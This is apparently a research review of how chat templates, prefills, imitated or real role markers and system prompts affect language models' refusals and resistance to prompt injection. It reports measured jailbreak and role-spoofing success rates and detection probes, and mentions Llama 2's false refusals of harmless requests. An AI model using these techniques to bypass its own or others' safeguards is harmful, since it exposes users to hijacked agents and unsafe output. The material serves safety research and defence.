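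Borrowed templates did not protect the newest models. For Gemma 3, they had about the same effect as no template, and for Qwen3 they were much worse. The Qwen3 result is puzzling because one of the borrowed templates is ChatML, and Qwen's own template is a version of ChatML. Results with ChatML should have been close to the baseline, where under 3% of responses were harmful, yet both Qwen3 rates are above 37%. Either Qwen3 is very sensitive to small details of the layout, or something besides the template differed between the conditions. Until someone resolves this, the figures are weak evidence about borrowed templates in general.

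The accuracy figures help show whether refusals suffer more than other behaviour, which Hugging Face's warning about wrong markers left open. The models that lost the most accuracy without a template did not also lose the most refusals, although they should have if a missing template simply made a model worse at everything. Qwen2.5 lost 22.7% of its accuracy and had an attack success rate of only 5.8%, while DeepSeek lost 6.6% and had a rate of 73.1%. Llama-2 lost almost no accuracy, but its attack success rate rose to 28.9%. Refusals can therefore weaken while a model's knowledge remains largely intact. However, multiple-choice questions are an easy test of knowledge, because they give the model a clear structure to complete even without a template.

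In a small test from January 2026, *Bypassing Gemma and Qwen safety with raw strings*, the pseudonymous author teendifferent spent a weekend sending harmful requests to four models with one to two billion parameters, with and without their chat templates. Without the template, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 60% for Gemma 3 and from 80% to 40% for Qwen3, while Hugging Face's SmolLM2 refused nothing. The author concluded that safety is not a basic property of a model's weights and disappears as soon as the prompt departs from the expected format.

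The figures don't support so strong a claim. All of these rates are multiples of 20%, so each model may have been given as few as five requests. In that case, a fall from 80% to 40% would be a change in two responses. Even at face value, Gemma 3 still refused more than half of the requests without its template. The weights were the same in both conditions, and a template adds only markers and role names, so the tendency to refuse must be stored in the weights, while the template affects how readily the model refuses. As an informal replication on newer and smaller models, the test found an effect in the same direction as ChatBug did, but it adds little evidence about the size of that effect.

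Several readers who discussed teendifferent's post on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, objected instead that the finding hardly mattered, because anyone with the weights can edit them to remove refusals, or can write the start of the model's reply. These methods are stronger than deleting the template, so the objection is fair for a determined operator, but it is less persuasive for one who makes a formatting mistake and does not know that the model has become less safe.

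### Continuing the template with a prefill

Unlike the other changes, a prefill leaves the whole template intact, including the assistant header. A successful prefill therefore shows that refusals depend on the model writing its own first words, as the work on shallow alignment would predict, but is not evidence that they depend on the markers.

ChatBug tested both prefills and template removal on Llama-3, Llama-2, Mistral and Vicuna, using the same requests. In all four models, prefilling a short, generic opening that signalled agreement, with the correct template in place, led to more harmful responses than removing the template. The judge rated 84.2% of Llama-3's responses harmful with the prefill and 50.0% without the template. The figures were 36.4% and 12.7% for Llama-2, 83.8% and 55.6% for Mistral, and 89.4% and 40.4% for Vicuna. A prefill also keeps the model in the answering role,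 so it produces fewer of the stray continuations that make tests without a template hard to score.

In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, published the largest study of prefills so far. They tested 50 open-weight models from six developers on 179 requests, chosen because they were unambiguously harmful. Most were about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request they prepared 115 prefills, with five versions of each of 23 types. The two judges saw the request and the model's response but not the prefill, so its wording could not influence them.

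Struppek and colleagues' main results cover six large, recent models. When they counted a request as successful if any of the 115 prefills worked, the success rate was close to 100% for nearly all the models. The lowest rate was 75%, for the version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next that reasons before it answers.

Pooling so many attempts produces high figures even when each attempt is unlikely to work. If every attempt succeeded independently with a probability of only 1.2%, the chance of at least one success in 115 would be

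1 − (1 − 0.012)¹¹⁵ ≈ 75%

This is only an illustration, because real attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. The results for a single type of prefill, with five attempts instead of 115, better show how easily each model failed. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next looks much more resistant by this measure, since the most successful type worked on about 32% of requests. For the other models, the pooled figures only slightly exaggerate how easily they failed. The most successful type worked on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and on more than 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and the version of Qwen3-Next without a reasoning stage. The choice of prefill still mattered, because some types worked on nearly every model and others on almost none.

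Repeating a request without a prefill was often enough to get a harmful response from some models. When Struppek and colleagues sent each request 115 times in the normal way, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful response to 83% of the requests. Most of the Llama 3 and Llama 4 models also had high rates. A persistent user could therefore get much of what a prefill provides from these models without changing the format. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused far more consistently without a prefill, so the prefill accounts for most of the drop in their refusals.

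Larger models were no safer. Within most families, the pooled success rate was about the same at every size, and in one family of Qwen3 reasoning models it rose with size. Shen and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They ran six ChatBug attacks, three of them prefills, on six models with between 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the most successful attack had an average success rate of only 22.3%. Both results could hold if larger models resist a few fixed openings but not a broad selection of them. The studies also tested different sets of models, and three of Shen and colleagues' six belong to Alibaba's Qwen series.

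Prefills can also make a model's answers worse. With almost every type of prefill that made gpt-oss-120b skip its reasoning stage, its score on 500 mathematics problems fell from 96.2% by between 10 and 54 percentage points. Qwen3-Next, which kept its reasoning stage, lost little or nothing with most types. Struppek and colleagues note that their harmful requests call mainly for factual knowledge, which depends less on reasoning. They did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, since this would have required experts in sensitive fields. They expect that most were correct, because the models usually answer harmless questions accurately.

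They also compared prefills with the stronger method that the Hacker News readers had in mind, editing a model's weights to remove its refusals. With five attempts per request, the edited models gave harmful responses to 78.2% of requests (Qwen3-Next with reasoning), 91.6% (Qwen3-Next without reasoning) and 98.3% (gpt-oss-120b). Pooled prefills achieved similar rates on the original models. Another language model compared the best answers from each method for clarity, completeness and depth. It rated the prefilled answers better in 86.9% of cases for gpt-oss-120b, but rated the edited model's answers better in more than 85% of cases for both versions of Qwen3-Next. An operator can therefore undo most of a model's refusals without changing its weights, although for some models the resulting answers are less detailed.

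In reasoning models, the results depend on where the prefill goes. These models write out their reasoning, produce a special token to end it, and then give the final answer. Struppek and colleagues normally placed the prefill at the start of the reasoning. In gpt-oss-120b, this had a pooled success rate of only 25%, whereas prefills in the final answer succeeded on at least 99% of requests. In the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, and in GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, prefills in the reasoning worked, but almost all the harmful material appeared in the reasoning, and the final answer often contained a refusal.

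Struppek and colleagues count these cases as successes. That is reasonable for a local operator, who can read the reasoning as easily as the answer. In an application that hides the reasoning, a user would see only a refusal. The pattern suggests that a prefill does not remove the model's ability to refuse. The model continues the supplied opening until the point in the format where it would normally start its answer, and then it often refuses. This resembles the earlier finding that inserting an assistant header partway through a harmful reply brings refusals back. In both cases, the harmful text already written may be part of the reason.

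## Tests of how models tell who is speaking

Deleting the chat template removes the markers that show who wrote each passage. A model could still recognise a request as the user's if it also identifies speakers by wording and layout, but not if it relies on the markers alone.

Most of the evidence comes from research on *prompt injection*, in which a third party hides instructions in a web page or an email and a model follows them when it reads the text. The models in these experiments are usually *agents*, which call outside tools, read the results and act on them. These experiments are the closest tests of what the markers do, but their findings do not carry over directly to local misuse, because someone who can only plant text in a tool result has far less control than an operator.

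### Three rules that fit ordinary conversations

Suppose a user asks an agent about tomorrow's weather in Paris, and the agent fetches a web page. The template puts the page in a turn with the role "tool". The page also has a tutorial on chat formats, which shows an imitation opening marker followed by the word "user" and the sample question "What is the capital of France?" The tokenizer correctly splits the imitation marker into ordinary tokens. The agent should report the weather and ignore the sample question.

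The correct rule reads the role name after the nearest real special token that opens a turn. It gives "tool", so the question is part of a web page. A lookalike rule accepts anything that resembles an opening marker and gives "user". A style rule ignores markers and goes by how the text reads. It also gives "user", because short questions usually come from users.

Edelman and colleagues construct a small network that can follow any of these rules, depending on its weights. It has two attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in the text. For the two rules that use markers, the first layer records whether a real or an imitation marker comes just before each word. The second layer then looks for the role name with the highest score, which in simplified form is

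score = (is a role name) + (follows a real marker) + η · (follows an imitation marker)

Each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false, and the weight η, between 0 and 1, sets how much an imitation counts. If two positions tie, the later one is chosen. In the weather example, the real "tool" scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the word "user" in the tutorial scores 1 + η. The network therefore reads "tool" if η is 0, but if η is 1 both score 2 and it reads "user", which comes later.

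For the style rule, the network gives each token x the value

ℓ(x) = log(p_user(x) / p_tool(x))

where p_user(x) and p_tool(x) are the token's frequencies in user messages and tool results. It then averages these values over nearby text, and a positive average means "user". To take invented frequencies, if "please" makes up 1% of the tokens in user messages and 0.1% of those in tool results, its value is log 10, or about 2.3. A curly bracket with frequencies of 0.1% and 2% has a value of about −3.0.

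| Rule | Ordinary conversation | Misleading style | Imitation markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real markers only | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Real or imitation markers | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Style | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |

Ordinary training conversations contain no imitation markers, so the term with η is always zero. Edelman and colleagues prove that the network's internal values are then identical for every η, so such conversations cannot train it to reject imitations. The style rule makes few errors when users and tools write differently enough, but it is not quite equivalent because it can fail on a short or untypical message. Experiments are needed to find out which of the three rules real models follow.

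### Reading roles from a model's activations

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) used linear probes to study how models tell who is speaking. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one property from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes at each token. A probe trained on real conversations would be hard to interpret because user messages have user markers and also sound like users, so the probe could learn either cue.

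They avoided this by taking 250 passages of ordinary web text and putting a copy of each inside the markers for each of five roles: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's own reasoning. The copies contain the same words, so a probe can separate them only by the markers' effect on the activations. The resulting *role probe* gives a probability for each role at any token. A reasoning score of 85% means that the probe gives the token an 85% probability of belonging to the reasoning role.

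Ye and colleagues then gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a short conversation about growing tomatoes in three versions. One had the correct markers, one had none, and one put the whole conversation, including the model's reasoning and answers, inside user markers. The table shows how strongly each kind of text registered as the role that originally wrote it.

| Original role of the text | Correct markers | No markers | Everything in user markers |
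|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The markers made almost no difference. In the third version, the reasoning text had a user score of only 2%, although every marker around it labelled it as a user's message. Ye and colleagues use the term *role confusion* for when a model registers text as the role it sounds like, whatever its markers.

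After the single conversation about tomatoes, the researchers repeated the test with 200 conversations on four open-weight models: the two gpt-oss models, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they moved user messages into tool markers, as happens when a web page contains text that reads like a request, the average user score stayed between 76% and 88%. The tool score should have approached 100% but was between 9% and 20%.

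Ye and colleagues conclude that the model's internal representation contains no boundary between roles, but their method suggests a weaker conclusion. The role probes could learn to separate identical passages only because the markers leave a detectable trace in the activations. That trace is enough to identify the role in neutral web text, where style offers few clues to the role, but in a conversation the style of the text outweighs it. A linear probe also detects only one kind of pattern, so a model could represent the correct role in a form that the probe misses.

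Position in the text can outweigh markers too. Ye and colleagues placed gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, with its real markers, 100 tokens into a shuffled conversation. Its system score there was about 5%, while unmarked text at the beginning scored close to 100%. They also used the ratio of the system score to the user score to predict which instruction the model would follow in 160 cases where a system prompt and a user's message conflicted. Given one case in which the model followed the user's instruction and one in which it did not, the ratio ranked the two correctly 74% of the time, compared with 59% for the number of tokens and 50% for guessing.

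### From a mistaken role to a mistaken action

A probe's reading matters for safety only if it correlates with the model's behaviour. To test whether it does, Ye and colleagues hid the same command in Wikipedia pages and asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise the pages. The command told the agent to send a private file to an outside server, and the text around it came from 212 different frames. Some frames stated who had sent the command, some imitated chat markers from other models, and some gave no hint of a sender.

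They ran 1,000 attempts and measured the user score of the command alone, without its frame. The success rate rose almost steadily with the user score, from 2% among the attempts with the lowest scores to 70% among those with the highest. Frames that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score. The score also predicted success within each type of frame. In a regression that accounted for the role each frame claimed, a rise of ten percentage points in the user score multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

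In a related experiment on harmful requests, text that imitated a model's private reasoning raised the attack success rate from at most 4% to an average of about 60% across six OpenAI models, as scored by a judge model. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers rephrased the text in a plainer style.

The strong correlation between user score and obedience doesn't show that one causes the other, because a frame might raise the score and separately make the command more conspicuous or urgent. Readers raised this point when discussing *A mechanistic explanation of prompt injection* on LessWrong, a forum with many AI safety researchers. One proposed a sharper test, which would delete either the marker signal or the style signal from the activations and see which deletion changes the model's compliance. The same reader distinguished identifying a role from granting it authority, since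 a model could correctly identify a command as part of a web page and still carry it out. Another reader had observed models that seemed to give their tools more authority than their users.

Another objection was that larger models can sometimes tell when someone has tampered with the text attributed to them, so results from mid-sized models might not extend to the best ones. Edelman and colleagues have since tested that possibility for imitated user messages.

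### Imitation markers against a real user's request

Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) had already shown in *ChatInject* that formatting can make an injected command more effective. They wrapped commands in the target model's own chat format and hid them in tool results. On AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents handle email, banking and similar tasks, the average attack success rate across six open-weight models rose from 5.2% for plain text to 32.1%. Commands in another model's format also worked, and they succeeded more often when that format was more similar to the target's own. However, the comparison changed the wording and the tokens together, so it could not show whether a model was responding to how the markers looked or to real special tokens.

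Edelman and colleagues used only imitation role markers, all of which the tokenizer split into ordinary tokens. They put these markers in a tool result, together with wording typical of a user. They call making text from one source look as if it came from another role *role spoofing*. A model that followed the correct rule would have identified all of the text as tool output.

The most useful addition by Edelman and colleagues is a control. An agent may decline a suspicious task because of who sent it, because it would refuse the task from anyone, or because it cannot do it, so they also measured how often each model carried out the same tasks when the real user asked for them. For each model, they drew more than 100 random pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task from AgentDojo's office setting.

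| Model | Imitated user asks | Real user asks | Imitated as a share of real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 29% | 104% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | 47% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 50% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | 67% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 66% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22% | 35% | 63% |

For four of the six models, an imitated user was almost as effective as a real one. Claude Opus 5's figure is above 100%, but the excess is within the margin of error. The control shows that this model carried out few of these tasks even for real users, so its 30% is not evidence of fairly good resistance.

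In a second set of tests, the attacker's task came from the same pool as the user's. These were mostly everyday jobs, such as adding a meeting to a calendar or adjusting a thermostat, but about a third of the injected cases gave the attacker a security-sensitive task, such as wiring money to an outside account. Attacks that imitated the user succeeded at least 98% of the time against five models and 72.5% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

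These rates apply to a permissive setting in which the attacker's text reaches the model exactly as written. Real tools often alter the text, for instance by putting a backslash before every quotation mark or replacing line breaks with a code, and this can spoil the imitation. Edelman and colleagues tested two models under such restrictions and found that Claude Opus 5's vulnerability depended on the tool's output format. The attack on Opus 5 failed with YAML, AgentDojo's default, but had a ratio of 83.6% with JSON, another common format. The attack on GPT-5.4 worked with both, with ratios of 86.6% for YAML and 82.6% for JSON.

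### Separating style from structure

The imitated user messages combined two false cues, so their success does not show which cue a model followed. Edelman and colleagues separated the cues in a test they call "Who Said What". They gave a model a conversation and quoted a few words from it. They then asked whether the message containing those words was a tool result and compared the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No".

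In one version, they merged the text of several real messages into a single message with no markers inside it, so a passage that a user wrote might sit in the middle of a tool result. Wording was then the only misleading cue. In the other version, they filled the messages with random web text, which gives no hint about its sender, and added imitation markers.

The models differed in which cue misled them. Wording almost never misled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation markers did. Wording misled GPT-5.4 more often. Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, gave the wrong answer every time in both versions, although it answered every question about unaltered conversations correctly. Edelman and colleagues found that the results shift with the phrasing of the question, and they report only the most effective of several imitation styles for each model, so small differences between models mean little. The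 pattern still contradicts the claim that models rely on style alone. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B against one of these cues gave little or no protection against the other.

### A detector that compares two answers

The software that builds the string always has the true role of each passage. If it could also measure which role the model has assigned to the passage, any mismatch would be a warning sign of role spoofing.

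The simplest test is to ask the model who is speaking. When Edelman and colleagues asked Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, both models misattributed part of a tool result only when it contained an injection that had worked on them. This supports the idea that successful injections involve a mistake about the speaker and not merely too much trust in tools. But the method takes a lot of compute, and attackers can defeat it. When the injected text also included instructions for answering questions about its source, detection fell from 100% to 0% for Gemma and to 25% for Qwen.

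Edelman and colleagues then trained linear probes to recognise tool output. Like the role probes of Ye and colleagues, these learned from text whose wording gave no clue to the role, but their training examples were whole multi-turn conversations in which every message consisted of random tokens between real markers. These probes worked better than probes trained directly on realistic injections. They detected more than 99% of the injections that had succeeded against the model at least once in eight runs, with no false alarms on clean data from 2,156 runs. They still worked when the injected text told the model to lie about its source.

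Even with no false alarms in a sample of that size, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about one run in 700, which would matter for an agent that reads thousands of documents a day. The probes also detect only text that the model assigns to the wrong role, so they would miss an injected command that the model correctly identifies as tool output but follows anyway.

### Real markers against imitations

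Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, found that imitation markers can be much weaker than real ones. They gave open-weight models injected commands in two versions with identical text. In one, each marker was a single special token. In the other, the tokenizer had split it into ordinary tokens. Splitting also makes the text 7 to 33 tokens longer, so to test the effect of length, they split ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until the version with real markers was equally long. This changed the attack's success rate by at most 1.7 percentage points in either direction.

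The table gives results for 400 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark that checks whether an agent calls a tool the attacker named. The last column is the difference, in percentage points, between the results with real markers and with imitation markers.

| Model | Real markers | Imitation markers | Role names in plain words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 98% | 40% | 52% | 58 |
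| GLM-4.5 | 71% | 11% | 0% | 60 |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 85% | 26% | 31% | 59 |
| Qwen3 8B | 83% | 75% | 20% | 8 |

In a second set of cases, where the attacker tried to steal data, the difference was 39 to 66 points for the first three models and under one point for Qwen3 8B. Imitation markers were less effective than plain words for Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS.

Edelman and colleagues' control used a real user's message, which arrives inside real markers, so their results can be roughly compared with Zhan and colleagues'. Dividing Zhan and colleagues' success rates for imitation markers by their rates for real ones gives 41% for Llama-3.1, 16% for GLM-4.5, 31% for Seed-OSS and 90% for Qwen3 8B. The ratios for Edelman and colleagues' six frontier models were between 63% and 104%. Edelman and colleagues partly attribute the difference to how well the attack is implemented. The two studies also tested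 different models, which may reach their answers in different ways. When Zhan and colleagues prevented Qwen3 8B from reasoning before it acted, the success rate of imitation markers fell from 75% to 36%, while that of real markers rose slightly. Qwen3 8B apparently needs its reasoning stage to work out from the text that a new turn has begun. More capable models may be better at this inference and therefore easier to mislead with imitations. Only the developers can easily check this on closed models, because their services do not normally accept real special tokens from customers.

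Zhan and colleagues also traced the effect to the vector, or list of numbers, that a model looks up for each token. In Llama-3.1, they kept all the tokens and replaced only the vectors at the markers. The attack succeeded 58% of the time when they used the average of the vectors for the split pieces. This rose to 98%, the same rate as with the real marker, when they used the vector of the most similar ordinary token. Splitting typed markers is therefore an incomplete defence. On all four models, an attacker who searched for suitable ordinary tokens and spellings came within 2 to 12 percentage points of the success rate without the defence.

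Post-training appears to strengthen this reliance on real markers. In three pairs of a base model and its post-trained counterpart, the latter favoured the attacker's tool more strongly when the markers were real. Zhan and colleagues suggest that real markers appear during post-training only where a new turn begins, so the model learns to treat their vectors as a signal of a new turn.

### What an operator gains from real markers

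Some software lets a third party insert real role markers, not just imitations. Willison noted in 2024 that Hugging Face's library had gained an option to split typed markers into ordinary tokens a year earlier, but that many programs did not split them. According to Zhan and colleagues, vLLM, a common program for running open-weight models, still turns a marker typed into a tool result into a real special token. Hugging Face's option splits only the tokens that a model's configuration declares special. Of the 400 most downloaded chat models, 255 have configurations that do not declare the markers around tool calls and tool results special, so the option does not split them. People who run agents locally can therefore face a stronger form of role spoofing than imitation markers, even if they have not changed any settings.

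An operator does not need to spoof anything, because whoever runs the model writes the real role markers. A third party who impersonates the user gains at most the user's authority, which the operator already has.

Success rates for role spoofing therefore do not measure how easily an operator can obtain harmful answers. Edelman and colleagues designed their control to remove the effect of refusals from the comparison. In their example, if a model rejects an injected request for bomb-making instructions and would reject the same request from its user, they do not count this as resisting the attack. A model could have a ratio of 100% whether it refuses every harmful request or none. Zhan and colleagues count calls to the attacker's tool, and most of those calls would be unremarkable if the user had asked for them. Of the experiments described here, only the one with imitated reasoning measured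 whether models gave harmful answers that they would otherwise have refused.

The findings are less directly relevant to local misuse, but they help explain the effects of missing and unfamiliar markers. A model that identifies speakers partly by style can still identify them when the markers are missing. In the tomato conversation, user messages had about the same user score with or without markers. So a failure to recognise the user's words probably does not fully explain why Llama-3 or Vicuna stops refusing requests sent as bare text. The missing assistant header, which would show that a reply comes next, is at least as plausible a cause.

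The results for borrowed templates are harder to reconcile with those of Zhan and colleagues. Llama-3 refused almost as reliably with ChatML markers, which are imitations for that model, as with its own. Llama-3.1, a close relative, obeyed injected commands far less often when the markers were imitations. The two tasks may require different amounts of evidence. For an injected command to succeed, the model has to conclude that one turn has ended and another has begun in the middle of a tool result, even though the real markers around it indicate otherwise. In the test with a borrowed template, no real markers contradicted the imitations, and the model only had to recognise that a user had made a request and that an assistant should reply.

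## Tests that remove or rewrite the system prompt

An operator can keep every role marker in place and still change or delete the system prompt. Deleting it removes any safety instructions it contained but leaves the refusals that developers trained into the weights, although a system prompt can still strengthen or weaken those refusals. A test that uses only the usual system prompt therefore cannot show how much of a model's caution depends on that prompt. For example, two models might each refuse 98% of harmful requests with a safety prompt, but without it one might refuse 95% and the other 12%.

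### Llama 2's default safety prompt

Meta's Llama 2 had both kinds of protection. Its chat models came with a default system prompt, which *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reprints. The prompt describes a helpful, respectful and honest assistant and prohibits harmful, unethical, dangerous or illegal content in its answers.

Meta also trained the effect of similar prompts into the weights. Its paper *Llama 2* (2023) describes a method called *context distillation*. The researchers put a safety prompt before a request, collected the model's more cautious response, and then trained the model to give that response to the request alone. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, write the general aim of this technique as minimising

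D(p₀(· | s + x), p(· | x))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, s the safety prompt, x the request, p₀ the original model and p the model in training. If the original model refuses a request 60% of the time by itself and 90% of the time after the safety prompt, perfect distillation would bring it to 90% with no prompt.

More caution can also mean refusing harmless requests. In one of Meta's examples, a model with a general safety prompt declines to write a silly guide to convincing someone that the moon landing was faked. Meta measured how often models refused harmless requests after training on different amounts of safety data. Even with all the data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless requests that only looked dangerous, such as one for the recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack.

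After users complained about false refusals, Meta recommended in an update note for the Llama 2 code (the Chinese platform OpenI hosts a copy) that the system prompt no longer be the default, and kept it only as an example. Meta attributed false refusals to causes such as overly broad instructions to be cautious. It also advised developers to keep using safety classifiers, which catch harmful content outside the model.

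This update changed the code around the model but not its weights. Operators who installed it ran the same model without the safety prompt, so safety scores obtained with the old default no longer described their set-up. Researchers could still use the old prompt, and Peng and colleagues treated it as Llama 2's default in 2024. They report that the 7B model failed to refuse only one of AdvBench's 520 instructions (0.19%). Anyone comparing Llama 2's scores across studies therefore needs to know which system prompt each study used.

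Meta's later models relied less on a default prompt. Llama 3 was first released without one. In a discussion of pcuenq's *Update chat template*, a change to the template of a Llama 3.2 model, a member of Meta's Llama team recommended using no system prompt unless the model needs tools. For Llama 4, Meta seems to have reversed the prompt's purpose. *Suggested System Prompt*, an unofficial repost of the Llama 4 documentation, recommends a system prompt to reduce false refusals and preachy language.

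A missing system prompt is therefore normal for many current models, and some tests already cover this condition without highlighting it. Qwen3's template, for example, inserts no system prompt. Shen and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B, in its own template, gave harmful responses to under 3% of plain requests. Unless they added a system prompt, this result shows that a recent model can refuse reliably with no safety instructions in its input.

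### Scores across altered copies of a model

Peng and colleagues compared several system prompts with an unusual measure called VISAGE. They wanted to know how well a model's refusals survive changes to its weights, because later fine-tuning makes such changes. So they took a model with weights θ, chose a random direction d of about the same size as the weights, and tested altered copies with weights θ + αd, for values of α between −0.5 and 0.5. For each copy, S(α) is the attack success rate on the first 80 AdvBench instructions, by phrase matching. VISAGE is the average of

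100 − S(α)

over the copies for which S(α) is below 100, and the reported scores average three random directions.

If five copies had attack success rates of 100%, 20%, 0%, 20% and 100%, the formula would leave out the first and the last and give (80 + 100 + 80)/3, or about 86.7. The score is therefore the average refusal rate of the copies that still refuse some requests, not the refusal rate of the model that people download.

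The role-play prompt in the table gives the model a new name, tells it that it is no longer an AI, and orders it to obey the user.

| Model | No prompt | Own default prompt | Role-play prompt | Llama 2's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 80.68 | 85.32 | 86.56 | 85.32 |
| Llama-3 8B | 81.10 | (none) | 78.40 | 90.40 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 20.78 | 74.11 | 52.65 | 85.66 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 64.90 | 82.04 | 75.54 | 73.69 |
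| Vicuna 7B v1.3 | 56.13 | 82.03 | 77.13 | 80.18 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 73.56 | 77.37 | 81.61 | 81.62 |

In all five models that had a default prompt, removing it lowered the score more than replacing it with the role-play prompt did. The drop from removing it ranged from 53 points for the first Mistral version to about four for Vicuna v1.5. Without a system prompt, Llama-3 scored 81.10, the highest of the six models, which suggests that its refusals come mostly from the weights.

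Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Elsewhere in the paper, Vicuna v1.5 scores 73.26 with what should be the same default prompt, about four points below the figure in the table. Llama 2's loss of 4.64 points is barely larger than that discrepancy, so by this measure the old default prompt may have improved its scores only slightly. A score for Mistral v0.1 with its safety prompt, however, would be a poor guide to the model's behaviour without it.

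Phrase matching can also count a repeated safety prompt as a refusal. This happened when Peng and colleagues gave Llama 2's base model the chat template with the safety prompt. If damaged copies of the chat models also repeated the prompt, the scores for long safety prompts are too high.

The results for Vicuna make it harder to separate the effect of instructions in the prompt from the effect of training in the weights. Vicuna's default prompt only introduces a chat between a curious user and an assistant who gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. It contains no safety instructions, yet deleting it lowered Vicuna v1.3's score by 26 points. Peng and colleagues suggest that Vicuna's fine-tuning rarely included conversations with an empty system prompt. If so, the prompt works as part of the familiar format, much as a role marker does, and the refusals learned in training become weaker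 when it is missing. This could also explain why a role-play prompt did less damage than no prompt, since it still fills the usual place.

Another result suggests that the prompt's literal instructions account for only part of its effect. Peng and colleagues tested safety prompts that an earlier project had optimised automatically for Mistral. The prompt for Mistral v0.2 is Llama 2's with a few words changed, and one change deletes the "not" from the sentence that forbids harmful content. It scored 75.53, slightly more than the 73.69 of the original wording. The prompt still contains other instructions to answer safely, so the model may have relied on those or on the prompt's general topic.

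Peng and colleagues conclude that Llama 2's prompt improves safety in every model. It does so compared with no prompt, but Mistral v0.2 and Vicuna v1.3 scored higher with their own default prompts.

### The same model with and without a safety prompt

An operator normally runs the unaltered model, so comparing its refusals with and without a system prompt is more useful than VISAGE for judging what happens when they delete the prompt. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the unaltered Mistral v0.2 with its default safety prompt failed to refuse six of the 520 AdvBench instructions (1.15%). In ChatBug, Jiang and colleagues found that a Mistral model failed to refuse about 125 of the same instructions (24.0%), and their description of the input string includes no system prompt. The prompt could account for much of that gap, but the two studies may also have used different versions of the model and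 different lists of phrases to identify refusals.

In a cleaner comparison, Su and colleagues tested three models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks that uses a judge model to score responses. They ran each model first with no system prompt and then with Mistral's default safety prompt. One was a publicly available model trained on example conversations. They made the other two by training that model further on pairs of better and worse responses, one with a standard method and the other with their own variant.

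Su and colleagues' variant resembles context distillation. The standard method discourages the model being trained from moving too far from the starting model's responses to the same request. Su and colleagues instead compared it with the starting model's responses when a sentence asking for an answer that meets ethical standards came before a harmful request. The model being trained never sees this sentence, but learns to respond more as if it were there.

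| Model | Direct requests, no prompt | Direct requests, safety prompt | Average with attacks, no prompt | Average with attacks, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.25% | 25.25% | 44.47% | 39.28% |
| Standard training | 27.50% | 20.50% | 42.00% | 35.80% |
| Safety sentence in training | 23.50% | 15.50% | 36.95% | 30.70% |

The average covers direct requests and ten methods of disguising or rewording them. For the model with standard training, adding the safety prompt lowered this average by 6.20 points. Changing the training instead lowered it by 5.05 points, and doing both lowered it by 11.30, almost exactly the sum. The two protections seem to have worked independently here, so an operator who deletes the prompt would still have the protection from training.

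The benefit from training depended heavily on the wording of the safety sentence. The table shows the best of four wordings, and the worst improved the average by only a tenth of a point. A few attacks succeeded slightly more often when the prompt was present. For example, the success rate of the AutoDAN attack against the starting model rose from 56.75% to 61.25%.

Su and colleagues mention two reasons why a system prompt can lower attack success rates. It can make safe responses more likely from the outset, and it lengthens the input, which increases the computation some automated attacks need. The second reason does not apply to direct requests, yet the prompt still lowered their success rate by seven or eight points. Safety instructions therefore helped these models, but most refusals of direct requests did not depend on them. Without a system prompt, even the starting model refused or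 otherwise avoided harm in about two thirds of cases.

### The authority of the system prompt

These experiments mostly test what a model loses when its safety instructions are removed. An operator can also write instructions that allow what the developer wanted the model to refuse, and recent training makes models more likely to follow whatever the system prompt says.

Developers train models on an instruction hierarchy. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the version OpenAI used for these open-weight models. The gpt-oss format has system, developer and user messages. OpenAI trained the models on examples in which these conflict, teaching them to follow the system message over the developer message, and the developer message over the user message. If the system message asks for one-sentence answers and the user asks for an essay about Paris, the model should answer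 in one sentence.

OpenAI had in mind companies that host gpt-oss and let application developers add their own message to every conversation. A developer could use this message to get around the model's safeguards. The hierarchy lets the hosting company set limits in the system message that the developer cannot lift, and lets the developer set limits that the user cannot lift.

On a local machine, the operator writes all three messages. If the system message is permissive, no higher message contradicts it, and training on the hierarchy can make the model more likely to comply. The model cannot check whether the system message comes from a careful company or from someone who wants harmful answers. Making models follow system prompts more closely therefore protects applications from their users but also gives local operators more control.

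OpenAI's tests measure the first of these effects. In each test, a system or developer message sets a harmless restriction, and a user message is designed to make the model break it. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model kept to the restriction.

| Restriction | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
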